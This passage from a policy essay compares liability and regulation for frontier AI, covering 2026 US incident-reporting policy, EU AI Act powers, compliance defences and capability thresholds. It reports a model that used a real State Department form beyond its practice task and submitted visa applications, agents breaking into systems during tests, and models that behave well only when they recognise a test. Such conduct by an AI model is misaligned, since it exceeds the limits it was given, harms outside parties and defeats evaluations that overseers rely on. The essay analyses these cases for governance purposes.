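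This result arises partly because the model judges every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the danger and the regulator is too pessimistic, approval will block useful AI models. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does well when developers know much more than officials and disagree with them only slightly. The new version also assumes the algorithm already exists, so it does not overturn the earlier finding that approval alone leads developers to design algorithms that are too risky. Together, the two versions support requiring both approval and liability. Both versions depend heavily on the quality of the test, because an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and then do harm after release.

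### Whether tort law should lead or support

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would choose regulation if they had to pick one instrument for frontier AI. They want to keep tort law as well, because it already applies to every risky activity and because companies would find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency. Tort law also gives companies a reason to obey rules when inspectors cannot easily detect violations. However, a case can take years or even decades, and most cases settle without setting a precedent.

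They also worry that liability lets the most confident company decide whether a model is released. Suppose five developers each have a model that is worth $800 million to them and likely to do $1 billion of harm. If they estimate the harm at $600 million, $900 million, $1 billion, $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion, their average estimate is correct. But the first developer will release its model, because it expects to owe only $600 million.

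Three months later, Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the basic problem is that developers do not bear the risks they create, and that liability corrects this directly. Regulators are good at making companies adopt established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make AI safe at every level of capability. On this view, no rules would be enough except a worldwide ban on AI above some level of capability, whereas strict liability rewards companies for finding new precautions.

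Weil would deal with slow courts by having legislatures write the liability rules in advance, and with overconfident developers by requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Weil concedes that this is partly a hybrid of liability and regulation. Insurance works well for accidents that a policy covers, but Trout expected insurers to offer no more than about $500 million for AI catastrophes. For losses above the policy limit, a developer's precautions would again depend on how confident it is that its model is safe.

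Despite their contrasting titles, both sides would combine liability with regulation. Weil accepts some direct regulation where liability fails, including rules on open releases and on protecting models from theft by foreign governments. Liability also does little about election interference, because the law does not compensate anyone for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues want liability to continue after a regulator is in place.

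They disagree mainly about catastrophes. Weil relies on near-miss damages, which US law currently largely rules out, so the case for regulation is stronger unless that law changes. But Weil's point about undiscovered precautions is a good objection to a regulator that only enforces a checklist. By 2026 Ramakrishnan was calling regulation "urgently required", partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating dangers that outsiders cannot study.

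### US policy in 2026

The American argument over liability began with an Illinois bill. *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, which would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" from their models, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss safety standards.

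Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent later accused the companies of warning about a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". The accusation fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill better than Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, which would not protect a company from its victims' claims.

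Eastland reported that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Their position resembles Weil's, except that Weil wants legislatures to strengthen liability first. Existing law has large gaps for AI agents, so relying on it unchanged leaves much of the risk with victims.

At the end of September, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and signed an agreement with the leading AI companies. The agreement endorsed outside auditors and safety precautions but is not legally binding. The task force soon had to deal with an incident at Anthropic, which had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model found the real form on a State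 Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

On 9 October the task force responded by warning that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this an obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

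In October, the government threatened companies for failing to report. The task force changed its approach on 12 November, when its officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The government offered this leniency to companies that reported, because officials feared that the old enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information.

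This advice concerns only agency enforcement, in which officials decide whether to investigate a company and seek a penalty. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can seek damages and a state can enforce its own laws, whether or not a federal agency acts. A company that reports the break-in may therefore avoid a federal penalty but give the hospital the evidence it needs to win. Only a legislature or the courts could remove that risk. At the end of November, companies were still choosing how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

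### The power to block a model

Anthropic has proposed giving the federal government more discretion. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The government could block a release if it determined that a model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. The provisions Ghaffary describes would neither cap nor extend damages, so victims' rights would still depend on existing law.

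Anthropic's bill is less automatic than its figures make it look, because an official would have to predict the harm and decide how likely it must be before a model "risks" it. The ARCH Act uses similar thresholds, but they apply to deaths and damage that have already happened, which a court can count.

The European Commission already has comparable powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

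Unlike a court awarding damages, the Commission can impose these fines before anyone is injured. Victims receive none of the money, and the maximum fine depends on the company's size rather than the harm. A fine of €1.2 billion would do little to deter a company from risking an accident costing €100 billion. The power to restrict a model is more useful against catastrophes because it works even on a company that could never pay for the harm it might cause.

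Discretion also means that officials may act late or not at all. On 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed months earlier that the break-ins happened during their tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). A private suit over one of these break-ins would not depend on that exemption or on the Commission's priorities.

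### Compliance as a defence

A legislature that combines rules with liability has to decide what happens when a company obeys the rules and still causes harm. American courts usually treat a violation as strong evidence of negligence, but compliance only as evidence of care, which a jury may reject. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts look at reasonable practice and not just common practice, so even voluntary guidance such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry legal weight.

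Developers would prefer compliance to be a complete defence. In the earlier example, the rule required $20 million of care, but the company spent $40 million because it might still lose in court. If compliance protected it completely, it would spend only $20 million, and the expected harm would rise from $20 million to $80 million. A complete defence would produce the right result only if the rule required $40 million of care. The regulator would need to know the right amount, which it seldom does for a new technology.

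*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a narrower exchange. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would be protected from tort liability only when customers misused their models. A developer could still be liable if its AI agent did harm on its own. The scheme's value would depend on the certifiers, who would have a reason to be lenient if they competed for developers' business. Ramakrishnan also observes that former employees of AI companies founded and run many of the organisations that test frontier models, and may still own shares in those companies.

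Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that any such defence could keep safety practice from improving beyond what the rules require. A legislature could limit this danger by making the defence partial. For example, the defence could cover only risks that the regulator had specifically examined, lapse if the developer had withheld test results, and expire after a year or two. Developers would then have a reason to tell the regulator about a risk before an accident, since they would have no defence for risks they had not disclosed.

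### Protecting incident reports

Waiving an agency's fine may do little to encourage a company to report an incident if it also faces private claims. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent did $40 million of harm to outside companies, which have only a 10 per cent chance of tracing it to the developer. An agency that learned of the harm would add a $5 million fine. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $45 million, while silence would cost an average of $4.5 million. If the agency waived the fine, reporting would still cost $40 million.

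A separate penalty for concealment could make hiding an incident cost more than reporting it, but the penalty would have to exceed $355 million if the chance of discovery were 10 per cent. If inspectors with access to the developer's logs raised that chance to 50 per cent, a penalty above $35 million would be enough. Inspection is therefore a more practical way to obtain reports than very large fines, and S.B. 53's limit of $1 million per violation is far too low in either case. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is weak evidence that companies will report without such pressure, because that incident left no victims with large claims.

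The law could go further and protect a company from lawsuits over anything it reported, but then even a careless developer could avoid compensating victims by reporting promptly. A better compromise is to keep the report out of court while leaving victims free to obtain the underlying logs. US law does something similar for air crashes. Parties to a suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use the facts its investigators recorded.

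Companies may also avoid learning about dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require developers to investigate and document risks, and treat doing so as evidence of care. They also suggest strict liability for some risks, since the outcome of a case would then no longer depend on records showing that the developer knew of a danger. Even then, evidence that a company's system caused the harm could be enough to make it liable, so it would still have a reason not to investigate.

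### When a measured threshold should trigger a duty

Some duties could begin automatically when a model reaches a measured level of capability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. For the yardstick, they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

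perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 256^(1/4) = 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and anyone with the model's probabilities and an agreed set of texts could check the result.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

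Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objection is sound. A developer could make its model less confident in every prediction without changing which word it assigns the highest probability. Perplexity would rise, but the model's answers would stay the same if it always chose the most likely word. Perplexity therefore has the same weakness as a tax on computing power, because a company can change the measurement without reducing the danger. Using several measures would help, particularly if they included tests of dangerous abilities and independent testers chose the tasks after training ended.

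An imperfect threshold can be useful if the duty it triggers is cheap. Suppose each model above a threshold has a 2 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and blocking one would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits. The expected harm is $400 million, so an automatic ban would do more harm than good, but an evaluation costing $5 million would probably be worthwhile. If the evaluation raised the estimated chance of harm to 30 per cent, the expected harm would be $6 billion and the regulator should block the model. If it lowered the chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected harm would be $20 million and the regulator should allow the release.

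Crossing a measured threshold should automatically trigger duties such as notifying the regulator, admitting outside testers and pausing a release until they finish. Officials then could not overlook a dangerous model above the threshold or give in to pressure to leave it unexamined. The more expensive decision to block a model needs judgement, because no current measurement is reliable enough to be the only basis for it. The regulator would also need the power to examine models below the threshold, since a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would try to stay just under it.
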